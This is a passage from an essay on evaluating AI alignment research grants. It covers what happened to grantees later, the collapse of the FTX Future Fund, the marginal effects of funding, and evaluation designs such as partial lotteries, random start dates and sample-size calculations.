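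However, *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that moving to a subject temporarily could lead to less influential research, because it takes people away from what they know. This is consistent with the pivot penalty. A researcher who leaves after three years has worked on the topic only as a newcomer, when her work was weakest, and the field loses the experience she gained.

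Researchers also leave for reasons other than money. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that they often changed direction between winning a grant and publishing the results. Experiments failed or turned up something unexpected, and new collaborators brought new ideas. Some employers moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19. Coburn recommends that funders offer longer-term stability, so that worries about job security don't decide what people study. Interviews with 21 people can't show how often each reason applies, but they suggest that an evaluator should ask departing grantees why they left before counting their departure as a failure of the call.

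Alignment may not follow the same pattern. Someone who finishes a grant on a neglected disease may find no other funder for it, whereas alignment grantees have had a growing number of funders and employers to turn to. More of them will probably stay in the field. But the rejected applicants have the same opportunities, so *G* and *R* may both be high and the difference between them small.

### Which alignment grants are old enough

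A two-year grant made in early 2026 ends in early 2028. Papers from 2028 will mostly report funded work, so the first useful count will cover papers from 2029, and evaluators can't complete it until early 2030. Four years of data, enough to look for the kind of fading that Myers found, won't be available until 2033.

| Grants | Money ends | First full year to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), 2015, up to three years | 2018 | 2020 |
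| NSF, first round, 2023, if an award lasts three years | 2026 | 2028 |
| OpenAI's one-year student fellowships, 2024 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Alignment Project, 2026, if a grant lasts two years | 2028 | 2029 |

So far, only FLI's grantees can be followed for several years. It is hard to generalise from them because they won their grants before anyone had built a large language model, when very few people worked on alignment and there were few jobs in it. Staying in the field after 2018 therefore took more determination or better connections than it does today.

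### Six grantees from 2015

Public records of papers and jobs are enough to follow some of the 37 teams. Here are six of the lead researchers:

| Grantee in 2015 | Subject of the grant | What came later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Teaching machines human values | Founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 and kept publishing on the subject |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of AI | Joined OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
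| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring people's values from their behaviour | Co-wrote the TruthfulQA benchmark (2021) and the 2025 study of models trained on insecure code |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Proving properties of systems that reason about themselves | Joined DeepMind and co-wrote a 2022 paper on models that learn the wrong goal |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Continued to publish on detecting unfamiliar inputs |
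| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Explaining the decisions of AI systems | Left in 2018 to lead AI research at the bank JPMorgan |

Four of the six clearly worked on alignment after their grants had ended, but the details make it much harder to credit the grants for this.

Russell and Christiano had both written about the problem before 2015. Kumar had already co-written a paper with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also won a grant. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the grants had gone to people somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Russell's new centre received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2016, while his FLI grant was still running, so his later papers are weak evidence of what one small grant can sustain.

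A count of papers can miss researchers who are still working on AI safety. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, and in 2024 he moved to a government job in AI safety. An evaluator who counted only papers would have seen his output drop after the move.

Dietterich worked on detecting anomalies in data before, during and after the grant. An evaluator who counts that as alignment research would find that alignment made up a high share of his work every year, and one who doesn't would find a share near zero, but neither would find much change.

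Following institutions instead of people gives a different picture. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which employed Evans and also had a grant from the call, closed in April 2024. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy the same year. Many of the people who had worked at the two institutes continued their work elsewhere.

These six are easy to trace partly because they did well, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 37 teams stayed in alignment. They do show that a researcher could enter or remain in the field for a decade after a small early grant, and where counting papers would mislead. A proper study would follow all 37 teams and the people behind the more than 250 unsuccessful applications. Even then, if about half of each group were still working on alignment, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, so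 the study could detect a large effect but not a modest one. It would also need the list of rejected applicants, which FLI has not published.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The comparisons above follow people whose grants ended on schedule and who had time to plan. The FTX Future Fund's grants stopped without warning. The fund, which got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022. On 10 November its staff resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

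This looks like a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that takes money from some of them and not others. Nobody lost a grant because a panel thought their alignment research was weak.

The genealogy of AI safety research lists $18.7 million in grants from the fund to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022, and puts the total at about $32 million. Redwood Research's share was $6.6 million. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return its $1.25 million, and the bankruptcy estate later sought information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. The fund had also promised money to many individuals, some of whom had left jobs or planned a year around the money.

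The organisations are easy to follow, and they kept going. Redwood's recorded income from its two main funders fell from $17.3 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, all of it from Open Philanthropy, which had given $10.7 million the year before. Redwood still set out its research agenda on AI control in 2023. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team became METR, which now measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Staff of the Center for AI Safety later wrote *Safetywashing*.

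The money may still have mattered. Redwood may have had savings, and nobody knows what it would have done with another $12 million a year. Other funders were also most likely to rescue well-known organisations. No one seems to have published a follow-up of the individual recipients, who had the least to fall back on.

The cleanest comparison would be between approved applicants the fund had paid by 10 November and those it still owed money. Who had been paid often depended on dates and paperwork, so the two groups should be more alike than funded and rejected applicants in an ordinary call. An evaluator would still need to check that the people paid first weren't the strongest or best-connected applicants.

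Suppose, using invented figures, that two years later 70% of the researchers the fund supported work on alignment, compared with 60% of those it didn't. The 10-point gap is the effect of losing this grant. If other funders had replaced the money for 60% of the group it didn't fund, the earlier correction for replacement would put the effect of having no alignment money at all closer to 25 points (10 ÷ 0.4).

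Other funders replaced some of the lost FTX money, though nobody has published how much. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. It also temporarily paused most of its new commitments in this area, so some researchers with no connection to FTX lost funding because of the collapse. Using them as the comparison group would make the damage look smaller than it was.

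Grantees who had already been paid were also somewhat affected. The bankruptcy estate could try to recover the money, so a careful grantee might have left it in the bank, which would also shrink the measured gap. Losing a promised grant may also do more harm than never winning it, since a researcher who has hired someone has to let them go. In US universities, even temporary cuts to a field's federal funding have had a lasting effect on how much money the affected researchers receive.

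Then, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A simple before-and-after comparison no longer works from that point, because interest in AI safety rose so fast that a researcher's alignment work could have grown despite the lost grant. Comparing paid with unpaid grantees removes the effects of ChatGPT that were the same for both groups, but not those that differed. People who had just lost their income had more reason to accept the new jobs at AI companies, where they might do alignment research, publish less of it, or drop it for something else.

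The result would therefore describe a funding loss in an unusually good job market. A similar collapse in a weaker market would probably drive more people out of the field. The people who lost funding in 2022 are still easy to reach, and the bankruptcy estate presumably has records of whom the fund paid and when, since it needed them to recover the money.

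## Finding out who gains most from an additional grant

An evaluation of a finished call usually produces an average effect: all the research that the grants caused, divided by the number of grants. A funder deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal effect, which is what one more grant would add. If *T(n)* is the research that a call causes when it makes *n* grants, then

*average effect = T(n) ÷ n*

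*marginal effect = T(n + 1) − T(n)*

The two can differ a lot because the next grant goes to someone the funder would otherwise have turned down. In this invented call, a panel ranks 40 applicants and can pay for 30:

| Panel's ranking | Papers each with a grant | Papers each without | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Next ten | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Last ten funded | 4 | 1 | 3 |
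| Ten just below the cutoff | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The 30 winners write six papers each, on average two more than they would have written without the grant, so the call adds 60 papers. Ten more grants would add another 25, or 2.5 each. A funder who looked only at output would see three papers per additional grant, compared with six for the original winners, and might conclude that the good applicants had run out.

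The top ten have the best output and the smallest gain because the qualities that impress this panel also impress other funders. A funder who could see the "without" column would skip them, fund the other 30 and add 75 papers. But that column depends on what other funders decide. If every alignment funder skipped the top ten because it expected another to fund them, the seven papers in that column for the top ten would not be written.

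The gains could also be smaller for lower-ranked applicants, since a weak applicant may achieve little with or without money. Comparing the output of higher- and lower-ranked winners doesn't show which pattern a real call has. The US stimulus of 2009 unexpectedly let NIH fund projects that its regular budget hadn't covered. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, found that the regular projects led to more publications, with greater impact, than the added ones. Some of the added projects were also shorter, because at least one NIH institute asked applicants to cut four- or five-year plans to two years. Gowder reports that, among NIH's grants to small companies, 19 added awards did about as well as 479 regular ones on most measures. These comparisons suggest how good the marginal projects were, but they don't show what the recipients would have done without the money.

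### Early-career researchers

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Dutch research council's Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. The council funded applicants strictly in order of their scores, so Bol and his co-authors could compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
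| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won that grant | 26% | 10% |
| Held a full professorship 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Within eight years, applicants who narrowly won a Veni had received about €180,000 more in later grants, not counting the Veni, than those who narrowly missed out. But publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff.

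Part of the funding gap exists because losers stopped applying, and Bol and colleagues found that this was not because they had left academia or the country. The percentages imply that about 44% of the winners who applied for the mid-career grant got it, compared with 25% of the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all losers would have won, so applying less often explains roughly a third of the gap. Winners who applied may have succeeded more often because the earlier award impressed reviewers or gave them time to write better proposals.

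The Dutch result is less encouraging for an alignment funder than it looks, because the grant changed people's careers without measurably changing how much they published. The later money also came from other competitions, and if those had fixed budgets, each additional grant to a Veni winner meant one fewer for someone else. An alignment evaluator should therefore count a grantee's later awards as a gain for the field only if the money would otherwise have gone to another subject.

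The Research on Research Institute's study of early-career funding, led by Vincent Traag, was much larger than the Dutch one and found a smaller effect. Of all early-career applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers went on to receive a later grant. Among those closest to the funding line, the gap was only about three percentage points, and the study estimated a chance of about 9% that there was no positive effect. Most of the gap among all applicants therefore arose because the winners were already more likely to receive later grants.

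The study attributes the rest mainly to winners applying again more often. In its statistical model, an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Earlier funding did not reliably raise review scores. The estimates may be less precise than the Dutch ones because most of the six funders had no strict cutoff. The study also had no data on grants from other funders. FNR, which supplied 1,263 of the applications, now gives merit certificates to proposals it considers good enough to fund but can't afford.

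Traag and his colleagues also tested whether an early rejection makes researchers better. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who applied again, those rejected the first time had better-cited papers between the two applications. But this difference wasn't consistent across funders, and it disappeared when the comparison included applicants who never reapplied. The most likely explanation is that rejected applicants mostly reapply when their work is going well, while funded applicants reapply regardless. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that rejection will help the newcomers it turns down.

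Young researchers don't always gain from winning a grant, either. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the Russian recipients' papers or on how many of them completed a higher doctorate.

### Scientists with nowhere else to turn

The largest gains come from a programme of very small grants. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) studied the emergency grants that the financier George Soros gave to more than 28,000 scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each received $500, about a year's salary.

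Scientists qualified for a grant if they had published three papers in approved journals since 1988. Ganguli compared people whose earliest qualifying paper appeared in 1988 with people whose corresponding paper appeared in 1987, just too early to count. Meeting the cutoff raised the share who received a grant by only 15 percentage points, partly because many eligible scientists never applied. To estimate the effect of a grant, Ganguli therefore had to multiply the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by nearly seven, which also multiplies any error.

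In the 2011 draft of the study, Ganguli estimated that a grant led to 4.8 additional publications between 1994 and 2002 for scientists who would otherwise have published about 3.5, and raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 from 50% to 90%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the published version reports that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science.

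The draft puts the cost at about $100 per additional publication, compared with $1.7 million for the NIH grants that Jacob and Lefgren studied. Wages explain only some of this difference, because $1.7 million would pay an American scientist for more than a decade.

In the draft, Ganguli also compares scientists in Moscow with those elsewhere. The grants had a large effect on whether scientists outside Moscow stayed in science, but Ganguli detected no effect in Moscow, where scientists had more private-sector jobs and probably more foreign funders to choose from.

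A similar difference appears among American laboratories. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied cases where NIH renewed a laboratory's main grant more than 30 days late. Laboratories with only one such grant cut their spending by about half over the 16 months around the delay, mostly by paying fewer people. Those with several grants kept their spending steady. Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the delays reduced publications, so this is evidence about who depends on a grant, not about how much research the money produces.

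### Large awards to people who already have money

Denmark's national research foundation funds centres of excellence, usually for ten years. Some of the country's most successful scientists lead them. Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, found that papers from 57 of these centres received about twice the average citations for their field. Performance rose with grant size up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Over the life of the grants, performance declined in the largest centres and improved in the smaller half.

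Bloch and his co-authors had no comparison group, so the high citation counts may just reflect whom the foundation picked. They cite a Japanese study by Ida and Fukuzawa that did have one, and it found that centres of excellence published more in four of eight fields and received more citations in three, including information sciences, but fewer in mathematics and physics. Large awards can therefore add to research in some fields, but not in all.

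Giving smaller grants to more researchers may add more than giving larger grants to fewer. In Canada, Fortin and Currie's *Big Science vs. Little Science* compared one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who had average funding. The better-funded researcher's most-cited article was expected to get 58% more citations than the most-cited article of either of the other two alone, but 14% fewer than the pair's most-cited article. The pair also produced 20% more high-impact articles. These are correlations, but funders normally give more to stronger researchers, which should have made large grants look more effective than they were.

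The Japanese evidence for small grants is weaker. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, found that life scientists with larger grants did more work on newly emerging topics, while the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen. But their measure divides everything a researcher published on such topics in the six years after the award by the size of the grant. A small grant therefore gets credit for work that a university or another funder paid for. (The Japanese grants didn't cover the lead researcher's salary, so someone else always paid part of the cost.)

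One person can also supervise only so much work. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* cites the biologist Bruce Alberts, who argued in 1985 that productivity falls once a laboratory has more money than its head can manage.

### What makes a grant matter

These results fit the explanation that a grant changes the most when the recipient has few other sources of money and the grant removes the one limit holding the work back. That limit was salary for the Soviet scientists and might be computing for a machine-learning researcher. Suppose a lecturer has a salary, a student and a good idea, but can't afford $20,000 of computing. The first $20,000 makes the study possible, and the next $20,000 may only add a few more models.

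The Dutch grants don't fit this explanation well, because recent PhDs seem to have few other sources of money, yet winning a grant didn't raise their output. Perhaps most of the unsuccessful applicants already had university salaries or smaller grants that kept their work going. If so, career stage is only a rough guide to who needs the money, and an evaluator should measure other funding directly. The explanation is also based on a handful of studies that differ in country, decade and discipline.

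### Four alignment applicants

No published study seems to compare the gains of different kinds of alignment grantee. The table below is an inference from other fields, and its entries are hypotheses to test:

| Applicant | Likely alternative without the grant | What may hold the work back | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-funded professor | Pays for the project from another grant, perhaps at a smaller size | Her own time | Her other grants, and whether the group gained people or only changed who pays them |
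| New lecturer | Works alone, or on a topic that is easier to fund | A first student or postdoc | When the lecturer hires, what the new person studies, and later applications for alignment money |
| Doctoral student | Writes a thesis on the supervisor's topic with the same stipend | Freedom to choose a topic, or computing | The thesis plan before the award, and the topics of similar students who lost |
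| Independent researcher | Takes a job, or does alignment research in the evenings | A salary | Job offers at the time of applying, and months of full-time alignment work afterwards |

Even the professor, who seems likely to gain least from another grant, can't count on other money. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* followed holders of NIH's standard research grant from 2011 to 2021. Only half of the best-funded quarter held such grants without a break, compared with 26% of the least-funded quarter. A professor whose main grant ends in six months may need the money more than a lecturer with a generous starting budget.

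If the Dutch pattern holds, winning a grant will do more to keep the lecturer applying for grants and moving toward a professorship than to increase their publications. An evaluator who counts only papers could then miss the main effect. The career benefit would help alignment if the lecturer keeps working on it.

How much a doctoral student gains from a fellowship depends on who chooses the thesis topic. If the supervisor's grant already pays the stipend and requires the student to work on medical imaging, a fellowship could let the student spend several years on alignment instead. If the supervisor already works on alignment, the fellowship may mostly free the supervisor's money for another student, and the evaluator should find out what that student works on.

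The independent researcher resembles Ganguli's scientists most closely, because the grant may be her whole income. But an independent researcher with offers from AI companies is more like the scientists in Moscow, who had other options. She might do more alignment research at one of those companies. The largest gain would probably come from funding a capable person with no such offer, but such people are also the hardest for a panel to recognise.

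A single funding call is unlikely to show which group gains most. If 60 grants are split equally among the four groups, each has 15 winners. If about half of the people in each group are still working on alignment two years later, the 95% margin of error would be about 25 percentage points for each group's gain and 36 for the difference between two groups, even with an unlimited number of rejected applicants for comparison. Funders would have to pool several calls to detect any but very large differences. Asking the applicants wouldn't solve this, since McKenzie found that people's beliefs about a programme didn't predict which groups gained most.

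### The case for established researchers

Measuring each grantee's own output may be unfair to a professor with a large grant, because most of the money pays for other people's time, and those people are often young. In the Danish centres, Bloch and colleagues found that the great majority of the additional money for new staff went to early-career researchers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* sets out other arguments for concentrating money, including shared facilities and the view that small groups often have too few people for ideas to spread.

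Suppose a professor would publish ten papers a year with or without an alignment grant, so the grant adds nothing to her own output. But it also pays for four students. Two of them would otherwise have found another alignment supervisor, so funding them adds little. The other two would have worked on something else, and one of them stays in alignment for the rest of her career. That could easily be worth more than a few additional papers from the professor. To measure this effect, an evaluator has to treat the students as recipients too and estimate what each would have done without the grant.

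A grant's effect on the field's reputation is harder to measure. A famous professor who starts working on alignment may persuade colleagues that the subject is respectable, as Open Philanthropy believed the first call had done. One could test this by comparing her department with that of a similar professor who narrowly lost. If colleagues who never applied publish more on alignment in her department after she wins than in the other, her grant probably influenced them. The first well-known researcher in a field presumably does more for its reputation than the fiftieth, so this argument for funding famous professors was stronger in 2015 than it is now.

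The argument about supervision may have become stronger over the same period, because MATS Research's interviewees described a shortage of senior staff. An additional supervisor becomes more valuable when a funder pays for 20 new doctoral students, but professors funded without students may have nobody to supervise.

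## Building an evaluation into the next call

Outsiders can't compare the winners and losers of the first alignment call, because FLI never published the names of rejected applicants. A funder about to open a new call can avoid this problem with little effort, but it has to decide what to record and whether to make part of the selection random before the first application arrives.

### Before applications open

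The application form is the best place to collect a baseline. On its first form, the Alignment Project asked for a link to an online career profile and the team's five most relevant research outputs, according to the AI Security Institute. Those five outputs make a poor baseline, because someone who has written two alignment papers and 60 others will list the two and leave out most of the rest. The evaluator should use the profile to collect everything each applicant published in the previous five years. The form had no question about what applicants would do without the money, so a funder would need to add one and have the answers sent to an outside evaluator.

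The form also asked applicants to let the Institute and its partners process their data under data protection law. That permission may not cover giving a rejected proposal to an outside evaluator years later. It is safer to ask separately for permission to keep the proposal and every reviewer's score, to look up later papers and jobs, and to contact the team each year. It is also better to ask before the decision, because rejected applicants have less reason to agree. CoARA's *Valuing unfunded applications* (2026) points to a project at Wellcome, a British foundation, that makes applications visible whether or not they win, but an evaluator doesn't need to publish anything.

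In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) used such records to test several rules for choosing among 10,625 papers rejected by the ICLR conference, which publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers. But Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the papers, so a funder shouldn't rely on public records alone.

The funder should also publish in advance what it will measure and when. If an evaluator tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the grants had no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. In *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, Stafford (2025) lists three requirements for a funder's experiment: a design that can show causation, an analysis plan declared in advance, and a commitment to share the results whatever they are. *Research on Research Registry and hub* argues that registering studies in advance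 helps prevent selective reporting.

Stafford's programme is developing a standard set of outcomes for such experiments. Those named so far mostly concern applications, reviewing and fairness, so an alignment funder would need its own main outcome. One option is the number of alignment papers each team first posts in the three years after the decision, with experts who don't know which teams won judging which papers count. The funder should also decide in advance how to count teams that stop replying and people who join companies.

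### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clearly strongest proposals, rejects the clearly weakest and picks at random from those in between. As a hypothetical example, the Alignment Project could have funded the top 40 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, drawn 20 at random from the next 40 and rejected the last 21.

On average, the 20 drawn teams and the 20 undrawn ones would be equally good and equally likely to do alignment research without the grant. Any later difference too large to be chance would therefore be the effect of winning, whereas an evaluator who matches teams has to assume that the groups are comparable. The Institute's staff had helped every shortlisted team with its plan, so the comparison would also separate the effect of the grant from the effect of that help.

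The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) had a panel sort proposals into three bands in a scheme that made 112 awards from 606 applications over four rounds in 2023 and 2024. NERC's parent body, UKRI (2025), compared the scheme with its predecessors. Differences in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were typically about half as large as before, but chance could explain the improvement, and NERC had changed many other things at the same time. Luck in the draw also helped. UKRI's *NERC 'Pushing the Frontiers'* (2025) estimates that a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 percentage points between white applicants and others, compared with about 9 in the actual draw. A draw cannot remove differences that arise when the panel sorts proposals into bands.

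An evaluator can use UKRI's statistical method, the permutation test. A computer repeats the draw thousands of times, using each team's real later output, and records the gap in output between "winners" and "losers" each time. If only 2% of these simulated draws produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals, then the foundation drew the same number by lottery from all eligible proposals, including the jury's picks. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, reports that the foundation funded more women, early-career researchers and minority subjects, and received no complaints from applicants. According to the foundation, the jury approved 17 proposals directly in 2017 and 85 went into the draw. If the foundation drew another 17 from those 85, about three would on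 average already have been jury picks, leaving about 14 newly funded teams to compare with 54 that received nothing.

The British Academy awards £10,000 grants by lottery among all applications that pass a quality threshold. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied and won since the lottery was introduced, and that rejected applicants are more accepting of the result. Both findings could complicate an evaluation. If a lottery attracts different applicants, the evaluation's results may not apply to calls without one. And if losing a lottery discourages people less than being rejected by a panel, rejected applicants may continue more of their alignment work, which would make the grants look less effective than they would in an ordinary call.

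The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties, according to The Irish Times' *Rise of metascience* (2024). New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a ballot after peer review for one scheme. Its applicants favoured random selection by about two to one in a survey that Wang cites.

The UK government's Metascience Unit is more sceptical. After simulations and trials, it concluded in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence is "insufficient" to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool in funding policy. One reason, Coe explains in *Metascience comes of age*, is that reviewers still have to decide where the band begins, with all the usual problems of peer review.

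That verdict concerns lotteries as a way to choose projects. Funders' reported results mostly cover who applies, who wins and how people feel about the process. Even if a lottery improved none of these, a funder could still use it to measure what a grant changes, as long as the funder tracked the applicants who lost.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, identify another problem with bands. In real review data, changing one reviewer's score by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3, because it crossed the edge of a band. They propose chances that rise with the score:

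*p = w × s + b*

*p* is the chance of selection, *s* is the proposal's score and *w* sets how steeply the chance rises with the score. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The funder chooses *b* so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In their example, four proposals compete for two grants with chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

An evaluator can still use such a draw by weighting each winner by 1 ÷ *p* and each loser by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the proposal's chance of winning. A winner with a 20% chance then counts five times. These unequal weights make the estimate less precise, and proposals with a chance of 0 or 1 can't contribute to it. Equal chances are therefore better for measurement, but rising chances may be easier to defend to applicants.

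### What one round can detect

The smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect depends on the size of the two groups:

*smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)*

*n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of funded and unfunded teams, and the result is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, plus 0.84, for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size).

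With the Alignment Project's 60 funded and 41 shortlisted but unfunded proposals, the smallest effect a comparison could reliably detect is about 0.57 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of teams' output is three alignment papers over three years (an invented figure), the grants would have to add about 1.7 papers per team over that period for the effect to be detectable.

A baseline measure of each team's output makes smaller differences detectable because it explains some of the variation between teams. If past output has a correlation of 0.7 with later output, the detectable difference is multiplied by √(1 − 0.7²), which reduces it to about 0.41 standard deviations, or 1.2 papers. The correlation may be lower for a call that attracts newcomers, who have no earlier alignment papers.

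These figures describe only random error. The 41 teams lost because the panel preferred other proposals, so comparing them with the winners is biased, and a larger sample wouldn't remove that bias. A lottery would remove it, but a band of 20 winners and 20 losers would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 0.89 standard deviations, or 2.7 papers. A baseline would reduce this to 0.63 standard deviations.

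One round can therefore detect only large effects. If it found nothing, the grants might have had no effect, or they might have added a paper per team. The precision improves if several funders run draws of the same size and combine the results:

| Draws combined | Winners and losers | Detectable difference | With a baseline correlated 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 and 20 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
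| 2 | 40 and 40 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 100 and 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 200 and 200 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Even ten draws would be too few to detect a change as small as the shift in topic of 0.116 standard deviations among rejected Swedish applicants. Detecting that would take about 1,200 teams in each group, or 600 with the baseline.

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, calculated the sample size for a different trial, comparing projects chosen by lottery with those chosen by committee. The trial would need 132 funded projects in each group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power. At a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications, which would take a large health funder 7.3 years to collect.

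Measuring the effect of the grant itself needs fewer applications because the losers provide data too. For the same precision, 132 winners and 132 losers would be enough, which would take about seven alignment calls with a band of 40 in each.

Merle Jacob, who reviewed the paper by Stafford and colleagues, objected that real cases with several funders are rare. The Alignment Project is one, but the AI Security Institute lets each partner score applications by its own criteria, so the partners would have to agree on one band or run separate draws. With separate draws, the evaluator should compare winners with losers inside each draw and then average the results, because applicants to different funders may differ in many other ways. Funders would also need to share names, since a team that loses one draw may win another.

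### Random start dates

A funder can also randomise when its grants start, so that no winner loses a grant. Suppose 30 of 60 grants start this January and the other 30 start next January. During the wait, the funder can see what the second group of teams does without the money. If 12 of those 30 teams begin their projects anyway, the grant doesn't determine when those 12 projects start.

The evaluator can then compare when the two groups post their first results. If the later group is only four months behind on average, paying a year earlier brought the research forward by four months. That estimate would be better supported than the full year the Alignment Project ledger assumed for accelerated projects.

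This design probably exaggerates how much funding speeds up research, because teams that know money is coming may wait for it when they would otherwise have found another funder. It also can't show which projects would never have happened without funding, because every team eventually gets funded. With 30 teams in each group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.72 standard deviations.

A funder who thinks alignment research is urgent may not accept delaying half of the projects by a year. A six-month delay would do less harm but would also produce a smaller difference to measure. The design does the least harm when a funder already has to spread its spending over two years.

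### Random invitations

Lotteries and start dates measure the effect of the money on people who have already applied. To measure the effect of the call itself, the funder can randomise who receives a personal invitation.

In an invented example, the funder lists 2,000 researchers in neighbouring subjects and invites a random half. Of those invited, 8% apply, compared with 2% of the others. Three years later, the invited researchers have written an average of 0.13 alignment papers each and the others 0.10. The invitations therefore led to 60 more applicants and 30 more papers, or half a paper per additional applicant.

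The evaluator has to compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they applied. Comparing only the applicants would reintroduce selection bias. The gain per invitation is also more reliable than the gain per additional applicant, because some people may read the list of open problems and start work without applying.

Researchers who weren't invited can still hear about a public call, so comparing them with those who were may miss much of its effect. The comparison can also exaggerate the effect if the number of grants is fixed, because newcomers who win take grants from other applicants, some of whom are in the uninvited group. The evaluator can check how much this matters by counting the grants that went to each group. Colleagues may also forward an invitation, so it may be better to randomise whole departments, though this makes the estimate less precise.

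Invitations cost little, but few people respond to them. With 1,000 people in each group, the evaluator could detect an average difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If the whole effect came from the additional 6% who applied because they were invited, their outcomes would have to change by about two standard deviations on average. The design works best when an invitation makes people much more likely to apply, perhaps because it comes with a workshop or help with the proposal.

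### Following everyone for five years

The AI Security Institute requires a final evaluation report from grantees, but its guidance mentions no follow-up of rejected teams. A fuller schedule for a two-year grant would treat both groups alike:

| When | What to collect | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Past papers, other funding, stated alternatives | The baseline |
| Decision | Every score, the bands and the result of the draw | Each team's chance of winning |
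| 1 year later | Main project, start date, staff and funders | Whether unfunded projects went ahead |
| 2 years later | Preprints and code | Changes of topic |
| 3 years later | Papers for the blinded comparison | The main registered outcome |
| 5 years later | Jobs, and papers from years four and five | Persistence |

To keep unsuccessful teams replying, the funder could pay each of the 101 shortlisted teams £50 a year to answer, which would cost about £25,000 over five years.

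### Choosing a method

The methods suit different questions, so the funder should choose among them based on the decision it has to make. The times below are measured from the funding decision.

| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs | First results | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of all applicants | What would teams do without the grant? | Answers before and after the decision | 1 year | Applicants overstate or misjudge their need |
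| Matching and difference-in-differences | Did winners change more than similar losers? | Names and past papers of losers | 2–3 years | The panel saw strengths that the records omit |
| Regression discontinuity | What did grants near the cutoff change? | Scores and the final ranking | 2–3 years | Few applicants are near the cutoff |
| Partial lottery | What did grants in the middle band change? | A draw, and later work by its losers | 1–3 years | The band is too small |
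| Random start dates | How much sooner does the work happen? | Start dates and first drafts | 1–2 years | Teams wait for promised money |
| Random invitations | What does being invited to the call change? | A list of possible applicants | 2–3 years | Few people respond |
| Topic similarity | Did researchers move toward the call? | Papers before and after | 2 years | New wording looks like new work |
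| Blinded comparison | Is the work new or relabelled? | Pairs of papers and two experts | 3 years | Experts disagree |
| Acknowledgements | Which papers thank the funder? | Full texts | 2–3 years | Credits don't show what the grant caused |
| Record of papers and staff | What did grantees give up? | Output and staff of winners and losers | 3 years | Abandoned work was never published |
| Search for company matches | Would a company have published it? | Company papers and system cards | 3 years | Companies keep some research private |
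| Long-term follow-up | Do researchers stay? | Jobs and papers of winners and losers | 4–5 years | People stop publishing |

A funder that can't accept a lottery can still keep the application scores, ask applicants for consent and survey all of them after a year. Those records support most of the other methods, and nobody can fully reconstruct them later.

### Cost, fairness, privacy and speed

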